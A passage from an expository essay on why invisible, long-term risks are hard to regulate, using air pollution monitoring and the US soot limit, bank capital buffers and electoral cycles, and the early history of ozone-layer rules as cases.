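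To measure the harm from air pollution, researchers follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates at different levels of pollution. *Historic air pollution exposure and long-term mortality risks in England and Wales* did this for black smoke, the sooty particles that the Clean Air Acts targeted. For each extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) of black smoke where people lived in 1971, their odds of dying between 1972 and 2009 were 7 percent higher, after allowing only for age and sex. Smoky places were also poorer, and the figure fell to 3 percent once the researchers allowed for social class, deprivation, region and population density. A small effect was still detectable in deaths after 2001, three decades after the exposure.

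The second step is to apply such a result to a population. If *r* is the relative risk of death for each 10 µg/m³ of PM2.5, and *D* is the number of deaths a year, then a reduction of *x* µg/m³ should prevent about

*D* × (1 − *r*^(−*x*/10))

deaths a year. A typical estimate of *r* is 1.08. In a city of a million people with 8,000 deaths a year, cutting PM2.5 from 12 to 9 µg/m³ would prevent about 180 of them. If *r* were 1.06 or 1.09 instead, the answer would be about 140 or 200. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the World Health Organization both provide software for this kind of calculation, which Sacks, Fann and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Public Health Benefits of Reducing Air Pollution*, compared.

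This is another case of the prevention paradox, because each resident's chance of dying that year falls only from 0.8 to about 0.78 percent. The estimated reduction also depends on a model, so an industry that opposes the rule can dispute the number of lives saved, whereas it could not dispute a count of 307 deaths after a flood.

### When China published the numbers

Even people who can see pollution may not recognise it. In November 2011, Chinese newspapers and the national weather service blamed fog for flight cancellations in Beijing and other northern cities, but satellite readings show that the cause was extreme pollution. The official air quality index left out PM2.5, and the local officials who ran the monitors had an interest in good results. Chai Jing, a journalist who later made a popular documentary about smog, recalled believing that pollution happened at mines and near factory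 chimneys.

The government began publishing hourly readings from a new national network at the end of 2012, starting with 74 major cities. By November 2014, the network covered 337 cities and about 98 percent of the population. *From Fog to Smog* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2019) used the staggered roll-out to measure how the information changed people's behaviour. Cities joined according to their administrative rank and earlier designations, so the timing did not depend on how polluted the air was that week. The paper compared how strongly behaviour varied with pollution before and after each city joined, using satellite readings to measure pollution in both periods.

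People had taken little account of pollution until their cities joined the monitoring network. Purchases of air purifiers almost doubled within a year of a city joining. Bank card records show that people made fewer shopping trips on polluted days, mostly by putting off things that could wait, such as supermarket visits and meals out. In Beijing, house prices had shown almost no relation to local pollution, but after monitoring began, homes in areas with 10 percent more pollution sold for about 6 percent less. A given rise in pollution was followed by fewer deaths than before, mainly among people aged 60 and over. Barwick and colleagues valued the health benefits at 122 billion yuan or more a year, at least ten times the cost of the programme and of the precautions people took.

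However, pollution did not fall in a city when the monitors arrived. People used the information to protect themselves by staying in or buying a purifier. These precautions are easier for people with money, and the benefits were larger in richer cities.

National policy was changing at the same time. The *People's Daily*, the government's newspaper, went from publishing less than one article a week on air pollution to almost one a day. In September 2013, the government adopted a plan with targets for cutting PM2.5, and concentrations in the region around Beijing fell by more than 37 percent under it. Because the plan was national, comparing cities that joined the network earlier with those that joined later cannot show whether the new information helped bring about the plan.

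The order of events also cannot settle whether a disaster or the data came first. *Air Pollution in Major Chinese Cities* says that efforts to curb pollution increased markedly after severe smog across northern China from about 10 to 23 January 2013. But the first 74 cities were already publishing readings by 31 December 2012. The January smog may have had this effect because readings were published during it, unlike during the 2011 smog, which newspapers had called fog.

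### False readings and foreign ones

Publishing figures helps only if they are accurate. China had automated its older monitors so that readings went to the national ministry without passing through local officials. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) looked for a jump in reported pollution on the day each city made the change, using 654 regression discontinuity designs. Actual pollution should be much the same the day before and the day after, so a jump implies that the earlier readings were too low.

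Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35 percent and stayed higher. According to the American Economic Association, the increase averaged 28.2 µg/m³ and appeared in more than 70 percent of cities, so false reporting was widespread. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, so for years people had apparently protected themselves less than they would have with accurate figures.

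The US embassy in Beijing had been publishing its own pollution readings since 2008, originally out of concern for its staff's health. They often contradicted the official ones, and in June 2012 a Chinese vice-minister publicly asked the embassy to stop. American embassies and consulates in other countries later installed monitors too. *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits* (Jha and La Nauze, 2022) uses satellite estimates to compare the change in pollution after monitoring began with the trend elsewhere. PM2.5 fell by 2 to 4 µg/m³ in the host cities, lowering the risk of early death for more than 300 million people. The University of Queensland (2022) put the health benefit in the median city at A$171 million a year.

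That result is harder to interpret than the Chinese ones. American diplomats may have put monitors in cities where local concern was already growing, so pollution might have fallen anyway. If the monitors did cause the fall, the most likely reason is that a foreign government's readings embarrassed the host government, which could not alter the readings. This would also explain why the air became cleaner after embassy monitors arrived but not after China installed its own monitors in a city.

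Publicity seems to matter more than information alone. *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* (2025) describes a randomised trial in China in which Buntaine and colleagues compared private appeals to regulators about polluting firms with complaints posted on social media. Either could inform regulators of violations, but only the public complaints let other people see whether regulators responded. The public complaints cut violations by 60 percent and the concentration of sulphur dioxide in emissions by 12 percent. Buntaine and colleagues concluded that regulators acted to avoid public unrest.

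Such readings are also easy to stop. The US government suspended public access to the embassy data in March 2025. *Air quality indicators* (Achanta and Aung, 2025) had used the data to study five Indian cities, and a journal withdrew its acceptance of the study because nobody could check the figures any longer. In at least 13 countries, the embassy monitors had been the only government-sponsored source of high-quality readings, according to CREA's *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*. Suspending access made no visible difference to the air, and the people who lost most had no vote in American elections.

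Researchers at the University of Chicago are testing a cheaper substitute. *Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* reports a pilot in five cities, including Kolkata and Kigali, that sends daily pollution alerts to influential local users of the social network X. The alerts had about 70,000 views in the first month. They rely on forecasts that average over areas about 40 kilometres wide, too coarse to identify one polluting factory. The researchers have not yet shown any effect on air quality.

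### From knowing to supporting a rule

Buying an air purifier is different from supporting a limit on pollution, and the nearest evidence on support concerns toxic waste rather than air. Texas A&M's Bush School describes a study that combined a 2021 survey of Texan adults with maps of toxic sites. People who lived near many sites worried more about pollution, especially when the sites were easy to see, such as petrol stations with storage tanks. Perceived risk directly predicted support for measures such as tighter limits on toxic substances, but proximity did not.

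A hazard appears to affect support for regulation only if people believe it threatens them. That would make support harder to build for invisible hazards, since a petrol station is easier to worry about than an unmarked plume in the groundwater. However, the survey took place at one time, so favouring regulation could also make people readier to see danger. On average, Americans rate their own community's risk from toxic air pollution lower than official measures do.

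Telling people about a risk may not be enough to build political support for precaution. In an experiment on the disclosure of environmental information, new facts changed how much people worried about themselves and their families and how obliged they felt to act, but not their policy preferences.

Campaigners often try to raise concern by stressing how common a problem is, for example that more than 90 percent of the world's population breathes hazardous air. The psychologists Lauren Eskreis-Winkler, Luiza Tanoue Troncoso Peres and Ayelet Fishbach found that this can backfire, an effect they call the big problem paradox. In one experiment, described in Kellogg Insight's *Why Big Problems Can Feel Small* (2025), more than 300 Chicago residents read about a local problem, such as a building that had broken the safety code, and rated how likely it was to cause harm. Their ratings fell after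 they learned how common the problem was, for instance that inspectors had cited over 10,000 buildings.

In another experiment, closer to pollution, two hundred people read about a suburban family with several chemicals in their tap water. Those who also learned that these chemicals were common in tap water were more likely to think that the family would stay healthy and that the government had made sure the water was safe. The researchers' explanation is that people generally believe the world is safe and assume that somebody would already have dealt with a serious, widespread problem.

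If so, the effect should weaken when people have less reason to trust that they are safe. The researchers tested this by describing the family as living in a poor neighbourhood. Fishbach's business school, Chicago Booth, reports that the effect disappeared, while Kellogg Insight reports that it shrank. Either result supports the explanation, but if the effect only shrank, trust in safety would be only part of the cause.

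Some of this reasoning is sensible. If nine million Americans have chest pain every year and most of them survive, chest pain is usually less dangerous than it feels. But the reasoning also made participants' errors worse. They underestimated the breast cancer risk of a woman with a genetic mutation that raises it, and lowered their estimate further after reading that more than 300,000 American women had the mutation.

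The experiments mostly measured how much harm people expected for one victim, whereas support for a rule should depend on the total harm. Someone who halves their estimate of the harm to each victim, but learns that there are ten times as many victims as they thought, should expect five times as much total harm. People may not reason this way. When participants could fund surgery for only one of two girls, those who knew which condition was common preferred to help the girl with the rare one. None of the experiments asked about regulation, so they provide only suggestive evidence about support for pollution limits. Fishbach did use air pollution as an example, saying that people who hear it is common conclude "I guess it's not so bad".

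### What protected the American soot limit

In the United States, a stricter limit on unseen particles recently lost the federal government's support. In 2024, under President Biden, the EPA lowered the annual limit for PM2.5 from 12 to 9 µg/m³. Industry groups and Republican-led states challenged the new limit in court. After President Trump returned to office in 2025, the agency stopped defending the limit and asked the court to strike it down.

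The EPA also weakened the case for such rules in January 2026, when it announced that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of limiting air pollution and would count only the costs to industry, according to *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026). If officials value each death avoided at $10 million, cutting PM2.5 from 12 to 9 µg/m³ in the imaginary city of a million people would be worth about $1.8 billion a year. Under the new practice, the official comparison would count what local factories had to spend but none of this benefit. Estimates of health benefits are uncertain, but leaving them out treats them as zero, which is far outside the plausible range. The change also hides the benefits from anyone who relies on the government's accounts to judge whether a rule is worthwhile.

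In February 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency repealed its endangerment finding, a formal judgment that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, power plants and other sources. States and environmental groups have sued to restore it, according to *Rebuilding GeoHealth*.

On 26 June 2026, a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused to strike down the particle limit. *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (King, 2026) reports that the judges rejected arguments from industry, states and the administration. All three judges agreed, according to *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule* (Daly, 2026). The EPA had argued that its previous leaders exceeded their authority and acted unreasonably by ignoring the costs to business.

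The Clean Air Act, which Congress passed in 1970, requires the EPA to set limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider costs when it sets those limits. The new accounting practice therefore matters more for rules in which the law lets officials weigh costs, such as many limits on particular kinds of equipment.

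The two outcomes in 2026 differed partly because of who had to make the decision. Greenhouse gas limits depended on a finding that the EPA had made and could itself try to withdraw. To withdraw the particle limit, the agency would normally have to propose a replacement, take public comments and defend the new number with scientific evidence. It asked the court to strike down the limit instead, which would have avoided that work, but the court refused.

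Judges do not uphold every precaution. One struck down the federal mask requirement for travellers, despite majority support, ruling that the law had not given health officials the power to impose it. The outcome of the soot case did not depend on most voters knowing that a limit of 9 µg/m³ existed. Both outcomes depended largely on laws Congress had written long before.

Voters did play a part half a century earlier. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in the year of the first Earth Day, when public concern about pollution was high. Much of the pollution that alarmed voters was visible, but the law covers pollutants that endanger health, whether or not anyone can see them. The EPA could therefore apply it to fine particles after most people had stopped naming pollution as a leading problem. This fits Peters and Hogwood's finding that a burst of attention can have lasting effects.

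A statute protects people from pollution only if officials carry it out, and opponents can still delay that. Litigation over how to implement the EPA's tougher soot limit was continuing in July (Lawrence 2026, *EPA's tougher soot standard upheld in court*). A court has since given the agency until February 2027 to name the areas that exceed the limit. Until the agency names them, their state governments do not have to draw up plans to reduce the pollution.

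## Bank capital rules: a danger that grows in good times

Nobody can measure systemic risk, the risk that failures spread through the financial system and damage the wider economy, the way a monitor measures fine particles in a city's air. Existing indicators often look most reassuring just before a crisis. Regulators who want banks to prepare for one must therefore impose costs while banks are profitable, borrowers are content and the evidence of danger is weak.

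### What capital does

A bank pays for its loans and other assets partly with money it owes, such as deposits, and partly with its owners' money, which is its capital. Nobody can demand capital back, so losses fall on it first. A bank with $100 of assets, $95 of deposits and $5 of capital can lose $5 before it owes more than it owns. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is 20.

Owners have a reason to prefer high leverage. Annual earnings of $1 after paying depositors are a 20 percent return on $5 of capital but only about 10 percent on $10. When a bank fails, however, depositors, taxpayers and other banks may bear much of the loss. Governments therefore set minimum capital requirements, usually as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. In that total, a risky loan counts in full and a safer asset counts for less. Under a 10 percent requirement, a $100 mortgage with a weight of 50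 percent requires $5 of capital.

Leverage also allows trouble to spread. Suppose many banks each have $100 of assets and $5 of capital, and want to keep their assets at 20 times their capital. If the assets lose 1 percent of their value, each bank has $99 of assets and $4 of capital, and must sell $19 of assets to restore the ratio. One bank could do this without affecting prices, but when they all sell similar assets at once, prices fall, which causes new losses and more sales, even though each bank is acting prudently. Banks in this position also stop lending, which harms firms and households that never dealt with a failing bank.

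In a boom, the same arithmetic works in reverse. A 1 percent gain gives each bank $101 of assets and $6 of capital, enough to buy another $19 of assets at the same leverage. These purchases push up prices, which produces further gains. Profits and capital look healthy throughout, while debt in the system grows.

### Why risk builds while measured risk is low

The economists Brunnermeier and Sannikov, in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, worked out how this can happen even if everyone anticipates bad luck. In their model, "experts" borrow to buy machinery and buildings, which they use more productively than households do. Experts who suffer a moderate loss can pay themselves less until they recover. After a very large loss, they have no payouts left to cut, so they sell some of these assets to households, which lowers prices and causes more losses. Small shocks that experts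 would normally absorb then have large effects.

Experts choose to keep a smaller cushion of their own wealth when the world seems safe. Lower risk from outside the financial system can therefore make crises more violent, an effect Brunnermeier and Sannikov call the volatility paradox. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank holds capital equal to twice the loss it expects in a bad year. If it expects to lose 4 percent of its assets, it holds 8 percent. After a long calm, it expects to lose only 2 percent and holds 4 percent. A 5 percent loss, which would only have weakened the bank before the calm, now ruins it.

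The model also implies that financial products designed to spread risk can backfire, because experts who feel better protected borrow more. The model shows how calm periods can lead to danger, but not how often this happens or how large the effect is.

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel owned by central banks, reached a similar view from the history of crises. One of them, Claudio Borio, showed with Philip Lowe in 2002 that unusually high credit relative to the size of the economy tends to precede banking crises. BIS researchers wrote that "the system looks strongest precisely when it is most vulnerable", in a passage quoted in *The open-endedness of macroprudential policy* (Stellinga, 2019). At such times, investors' optimism raises asset prices and lowers the extra return they ask for on risky loans, so neither can be used to detect that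 the optimism is mistaken.

The American public noticed the danger only after the crisis had begun. In January 2008, about six months after the banking crisis began, 18 percent of Americans named the economy in general as the country's most important problem, according to Gallup's *Economy Surpasses Iraq as Most Important Problem*. By November, that share had risen to 58 percent. Including specific answers such as unemployment, Gallup found that 77 percent named an economic problem in December. This broader share reached 86 percent in February 2009 and fell to about two-thirds by May (Gallup (2009)).

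These answers reflect the recession more than any opinion about banks, and people who named unemployment did not necessarily want higher capital requirements. But public concern peaked when raising requirements would have been most harmful, because banks short of capital would have met them by lending less.

### A buffer for good times

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body that drafts standards for bank regulators, tried to solve this problem with the countercyclical capital buffer. National authorities impose this extra capital requirement when credit is growing dangerously fast and remove it when trouble comes. The buffer is mainly meant to let banks absorb losses and keep lending in a crisis, though it may also restrain the boom.

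The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out a starting point for deciding how large the buffer should be. Officials first divide the total debt of households and non-financial firms by GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year. They then estimate the ratio's long-term trend with a statistical filter that gives recent figures more weight and uses only figures up to the date in question. The difference between the ratio and its trend is the credit gap. If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the buffer is zero. If it is 10 or more, the buffer is 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. In between,

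*buffer* = 2.5% × (*gap* − 2) / (10 − 2)

In early 2006, British households and firms owed £1,708 billion and annual GDP was £1,271 billion, so debt was 134.3 percent of GDP. The trend was 128.1 percent, so the gap was 6.2 points. The buffer would therefore have been 2.5 × (6.2 − 2)/8, or about 1.3 percent of risk-weighted assets. A bank with £100 billion of these assets would have needed about £1.3 billion of extra capital.

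By the third quarter of 2006, the gap had reached 10 points, enough for the maximum buffer. Authorities normally give banks up to a year to comply with an increase. If officials had followed the guide immediately, the full requirement would have taken effect in the third quarter of 2007, the quarter in which the Basel Committee says Britain's crisis began. Any delay would have put it after the crisis had started.

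The guide would have worked well before some crises and failed before others. The table uses the Basel Committee's figures for the average credit gap in the year before each crisis.

| Country and start of crisis | Average credit gap (points) | Buffer under the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2008 | 53.2 | 2.5% |
| United States, 2007 | 11.5 | 2.5% |
| United Kingdom, 2007 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| Spain, 1993 | 3.3 | 0.4% |
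| Switzerland, 2007 | 1.2 | 0 |
| France, 1994 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Germany, 2007 | −11.2 | 0 |

German and Swiss banks got into trouble largely through their business abroad, which domestic credit figures do not cover. The rule partly addresses this by requiring banks to apply each foreign country's buffer to their lending there. The Basel Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by looking at past crises, so their success in predicting those crises is weaker evidence than it appears.

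Following the guide mechanically would also have kept the buffer in place too long. Britain's credit gap rose to 23.8 points in early 2009, partly because GDP was shrinking, when banks needed the buffer removed. A long boom can distort the trend too. An EU official told Stellinga that in some countries the gap was minus 25 points and might take 50 years to recover. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a reply to the critics, accepts that many objections have merit but argues that the gap is a robust single indicator of growing vulnerability across many countries and crises. For these reasons, the Basel Committee tells authorities to treat the guide as a starting point and use their judgement.

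### The bias towards inaction

When the decision is left to their judgement, officials tend towards inaction. Banks and borrowers feel the cost of tighter rules at once, but nobody can observe a crisis that was prevented. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, call this reluctance to act early on uncertain risks "policy inertia". People who build levees face the same problem, although most people agree that the river will flood one day.

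A made-up example shows how weak the feedback is. Suppose a country has a 4 percent chance of a banking crisis each year, and a buffer would halve it. If a crisis costs $100 billion and the buffer costs $1 billion a year, the buffer is worth having, because it saves an average of $2 billion a year. Yet the country has a 66 percent chance of getting through ten years without a crisis even if it has no buffer, compared with 82 percent if it has one. A regulator who does nothing will therefore seem to have been right in about two decades out of three. A regulator who requires the buffer will probably see no crisis either, and in about four out of five of those crisis-free decades, there would have been no crisis without the buffer.

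In the United States, the credit gap was at least 6.9 points throughout the five years before the crisis that began in 2007, so the guide implied a buffer of at least 1.5 percent throughout. An official who imposed one in 2002 would have had to defend it through five years in which banks prospered, and others could reasonably have concluded from those years that the official was wrong.

Stellinga found from policy documents and confidential interviews that European policymakers at first wanted a rule that would raise the capital buffer automatically. They wanted to spare regulators from having to justify each increase to optimistic bankers and politicians. They dropped the idea for reasons that Stellinga traces to the nature of systemic risk.

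One reason was that the danger was hard to measure. Crises often follow financial innovations, so indicators that fitted the last crisis may miss the next one. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors such dangers for the EU, developed colour-coded maps of risk but decided not to publish them. One policymaker said that many of the indicators turned green just when officials were most worried.

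Officials also feared that banks might rearrange their business to avoid triggering an indicator, which would then no longer measure the danger. A sudden increase in capital requirements might also make investors think that the authorities knew of imminent trouble, and so start the panic it was meant to prevent. The resulting framework lists many possible indicators and leaves the decision to supervisors. Britain's Financial Policy Committee, for example, had 18 core indicators and no formula for combining them.

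Stellinga offers this as an alternative to the usual explanations for weak reform, such as lobbying by banks. Regulators have an interest in describing their caution as technical, so interviews with them can't show how much lobbying mattered. But the false signals do occur, and an automatic rule based on the credit gap would have left Germany with no buffer in 2007.

### Credit rules before elections

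Pressure from voters is easier to test, because the dates of many elections are set years in advance. Müller (2019), in *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation*, examined 221 elections in 58 countries between 2000 and 2014. Macroprudential rules are meant to protect the financial system as a whole rather than individual banks. Müller focused on extra capital requirements for particular kinds of lending, mainly mortgages and consumer credit, and compared changes to them in the quarter before an election with changes at other times. Müller controlled for fixed differences between countries, worldwide events in each quarter, and economic conditions such as growth, credit and bank profits.

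Regulators were less likely to tighten these requirements just before an election. On an index where +1 means one tightening and −1 one loosening, the average change per quarter was +0.011. In quarters before an election, it was 0.029 lower. This gap was 0.053 before close elections and close to zero when the winner had a comfortable margin. The gap was more than twice as large as usual during credit booms, when regulators had the most reason to act. Müller found little evidence that regulators caught up after elections, though this result was less certain.

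These estimates depend on only 51 changes in the sectoral requirements. None of the tightenings came in a quarter before an election, but about 6 percent of the quarters preceded one, so only about three changes would be expected there by chance. To test whether the pattern was luck, Müller made up 1,000 sets of election dates, and fewer than 1 percent of them produced a pattern as strong. Two other datasets also showed an electoral cycle, so it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

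Müller's evidence suggests that politicians were worried about voters rather than banks. The pattern was strongest for rules that affect ordinary borrowers, and there was much less evidence of it for general capital requirements. It was no stronger in countries where banks had more political connections. But the measures of those connections are rough, and they show only whether connected banks win extra favours before elections, so they do not rule out steady lobbying every year. Politicians may worry about voters because, according to research by Antoniades and Calomiris that Müller cites, Americans punished incumbent presidential candidates when mortgage credit dried up but did not reward them when it boomed.

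Politicians can intervene openly. Before Ireland's 2007 election, at the height of the housing boom, the government promised to cut the tax that first-time buyers paid on a home. Eight weeks before Germany's 2017 election, parliament blocked a limit on household borrowing relative to income.

### Who decides

Many governments tried to make someone responsible for such decisions by creating financial stability committees, which usually bring together the central bank, the bank regulator and the finance ministry. Edge and Liang counted 47 among 58 countries in 2017, up from 12 before the crisis. Only 13 had all the features they considered important for acting: a basis in law, a chair, a voting procedure, and some power over policy, such as the right to make another agency follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. Only two committees could set the countercyclical buffer themselves.

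By May 2019, 14 countries had used the buffer, about a quarter of those that had set up the necessary procedures. Edge and Liang compared these countries with the rest, allowing for credit growth and other conditions. Countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest, and they responded more to credit growth. Small committees did better than large ones. The probability of use was 45 to 50 percent where a committee or the finance ministry set the buffer, or where a committee formally advised on it, about three times the probability where the existing bank regulator decided.

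Finance ministries, which politicians run, were more willing to act than bank regulators. This is surprising because the usual advice is to give unpopular decisions to independent experts, as most countries do with interest rates. Edge and Liang suggest that regulators may be used to thinking about the safety of one bank at a time, while a body with a new task has to build a new way of assessing the whole system. The comparison is small, since finance ministries or governments set the buffer in only four countries. Governments that suffered badly in 2008 may also have been more eager to create strong committees and to use the buffer, though the results held after Edge and Liang controlled for the severity of bank losses.

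Müller's results are similar. Central bank independence reduced electoral pressure on interest rates but generally not on credit rules, and Müller found some evidence that financial stability committees reduced the pressure on credit rules. Edge and Liang took no position on whether the countries that used the buffer were right to do so, and a strong committee can also act more decisively on a mistaken judgment.

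### Three centuries of tightening and loosening

Governments also loosen existing rules in booms. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher, 2018) covers ten famous financial booms and busts, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the crises of 2008 and after. In most of them, governments encouraged the boom by weakening rules, subsidising credit or supervising banks less closely. After the crash, those in office lost power and their successors imposed strict rules, some of which did not last through the next boom. After the South Sea Bubble, Britain enforced the Bubble Act, which banned joint-stock companies that lacked Parliament's approval. Parliament repealed it under heavy lobbying in 1825, at the height of the next bubble. The Swedish crisis of the 1990s fitted the pattern least well.

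Dagher selected spectacular booms that ended in crashes, so the study cannot show how often governments loosen rules without a crisis following. Regulation is also hard to measure, so the pattern depends on historians' judgements of each episode. Other work makes the pattern more plausible. *Political Booms, Financial Crises* (Herrera, Ordoñez and Trebesch, 2014) found that a rise in a government's popularity predicts a financial crisis even after accounting for credit growth. In the model in *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022), competent politicians take risks with regulation partly to show voters that they are competent.

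### From Dodd-Frank to 2026

The United States has gone through much of one such cycle since 2008. In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created a financial stability committee and imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion of assets. It also required these banks to undergo annual stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how much capital each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession.

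By early 2018, share prices were high and the crisis was nearly ten years old. Dagher noted in a column for ProMarket that newly appointed regulators were signalling a softer approach and that the Senate had just passed a bill to relieve small and mid-sized banks. The bill became law that May, six months before congressional elections, and raised the threshold for the strictest supervision to $250 billion. Müller lists other signs of loosening in the same period. The Federal Reserve stopped failing banks on qualitative aspects of the stress test and chose not to raise the countercyclical buffer during the expansion.

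Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had grown quickly and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, but under the rules for a bank of its size, most of those losses did not reduce its official capital. The bank announced a loss on 8 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

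The Federal Reserve's own review blamed the bank's managers first. It also criticised supervisors for acting too slowly, and concluded that the looser approach after the 2018 law had made supervision less effective. The bank might have failed under the old rules too, since its losses came from an ordinary rise in interest rates that it had not prepared for. Most of its customers did not see the danger, though they could have found it in the notes to its accounts.

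The failure led American regulators to propose, in July 2023, raising large banks' capital requirements substantially to complete the Basel reforms. Banks campaigned hard against the plan, and there were few visible victims to campaign for because the government had guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits. Regulators never adopted the plan. On 19 March 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced it with proposals that would lower requirements, as the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) describes.

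The regulators estimated that one of the proposals would cut capital requirements for banks with $100 billion to $700 billion of assets by 3 percent. Together with changes to the stress tests, the cut would be more than 5 percent, according to Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency expected a 6.9 percent reduction for the national banks it supervises and spoke of "resetting the risk tolerance for the banking system" (OCC (2026)). For a bank that has to hold capital worth 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a 5 percent cut lowers the requirement to 9.5 percent. This half-point reduction is a fifth of the maximum countercyclical buffer, so the loosening is modest and does not restore the rules of 2007.

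In September 2026, the Federal Reserve voted 6 to 1 to average each bank's stress test results over two years and to ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging makes capital requirements more predictable, but they will also respond more slowly when a bank's position suddenly worsens.

In the June 2026 stress test, the largest banks' capital fell by the smallest amount since the Federal Reserve reformed the tests in 2020, according to Campbell's *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026). These results are weak evidence that banks need less capital. Banks may have become safer, but good results are also to be expected late in a boom, when loans are performing well.

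Europe has loosened its rules too, partly to keep its banks competitive with American ones. In 2025, Britain and the EU postponed parts of the Basel reforms to 2027. That December, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for capital across the British banking system from about 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets.

### The case for lower requirements

Supporters of the American changes argue that capital requirements reduce lending. *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026), in the American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal, describes the three proposals as part of an effort to increase lending. The regulators also say that requirements introduced one by one since 2008 overlap, and the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes a review of the whole framework to remove duplication. Overlap is a good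 reason to change the rules, whatever the state of the economy.

The effect of a higher capital requirement on lending depends on how banks meet it. Suppose the requirement rises from 10 to 11 percent of loans, shareholders expect a 10 percent return and depositors receive 4 percent. A bank that raises new capital replaces 1 percent of its funding with money that costs 6 percentage points more, so it needs to raise its loan rates by only 0.06 percentage points. A bank that keeps the same amount of capital must cut its lending by about 9 percent. Banks are more likely to raise capital when they have time and good profits, which is a reason to increase requirements in a boom. Lowering requirements may not increase lending, because banks could also use the freed capital for dividends and share buybacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital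 Rules* (2026).

Marchionne, Pisicoli and Fratianni (2021), in *Regulation, financial crises, and liberalization traps*, studied 138 countries from 1996 to 2017 and found that the risk of a financial crisis was highest under moderate regulation and lower under light or strict regulation. Slightly loosening strict rules may therefore raise the risk, but so may tightening very light ones. Brunnermeier and Sannikov add that badly designed requirements can make banks sell assets in a downturn while doing little to restrain them in good times. In their model, it is nevertheless better to make banks build up capital in good times and to relax the rules in bad ones.

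The strongest objection to the countercyclical buffer is that regulators cannot reliably recognise a dangerous boom. Germany's figures in 2007 support this objection, as do the years of apparent false alarms in the United States. But it is a stronger argument against adjusting capital requirements to forecasts than against having them at all, because if nobody can tell when a crisis is coming, banks need capital before there is any sign of one.

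Britain's Financial Policy Committee planned to keep its countercyclical buffer above zero even in normal times, so that it could lower the buffer in an unexpected crisis. The pandemic was such a crisis, and no measure of credit could have predicted it. In March 2020, many countries lowered their buffers to help banks keep lending, the first time that authorities had widely done so in a downturn. Countries that had left the buffer at zero could not do the same.

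## The ozone layer: strong rules against a harm few could see

Bank regulators are supposed to act while a danger is still hard to measure, but they seldom do. Governments did act early to protect the ozone layer, even though the harm was invisible, spread over the whole world and decades away. Seven years before anyone reported a large loss of ozone, the United States banned most of the spray cans that contributed to it. A binding treaty followed, and governments have tightened it repeatedly.

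### A theory about spray cans

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it, mostly 15 to 30 kilometres up in the stratosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that neither burn nor poison people, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators and as propellants in spray cans. By 1968, companies were selling 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

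In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the stability of CFCs was what made them dangerous. Almost nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift up until intense ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first destroys an ozone molecule and the second frees the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another.

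In 1974, Molina and Rowland estimated that the atmosphere held about five years' worth of CFC production and that the gases would last for 40 to 150 years. If production stayed constant and a molecule lasted 50 years on average, the gas would build up to 50 years' worth, ten times the 1974 amount. Halving production would still let the amount rise fivefold. Even if production stopped, about 82 percent of the gas would remain after ten years. Governments that waited for visible damage would therefore have faced decades more of it.

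### Rules before the hole

Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays because of the theory alone, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols. Nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone that could be blamed on them. But the ban was cheap, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants, pumps or roll-on sticks. It did not cover refrigerators, foams or solvents, and most other countries did less.

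Attention then faded, and scientists became somewhat less alarmed. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences had estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy more than 16 percent of the ozone layer. By 1984, its estimate had fallen to 2 to 4 percent, so a legislator who lost interest in those years could have been following the evidence.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1974 that it would stop making them if good evidence showed they were harmful. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) casts doubt on whether the company ever expected to have to do so, and DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980.

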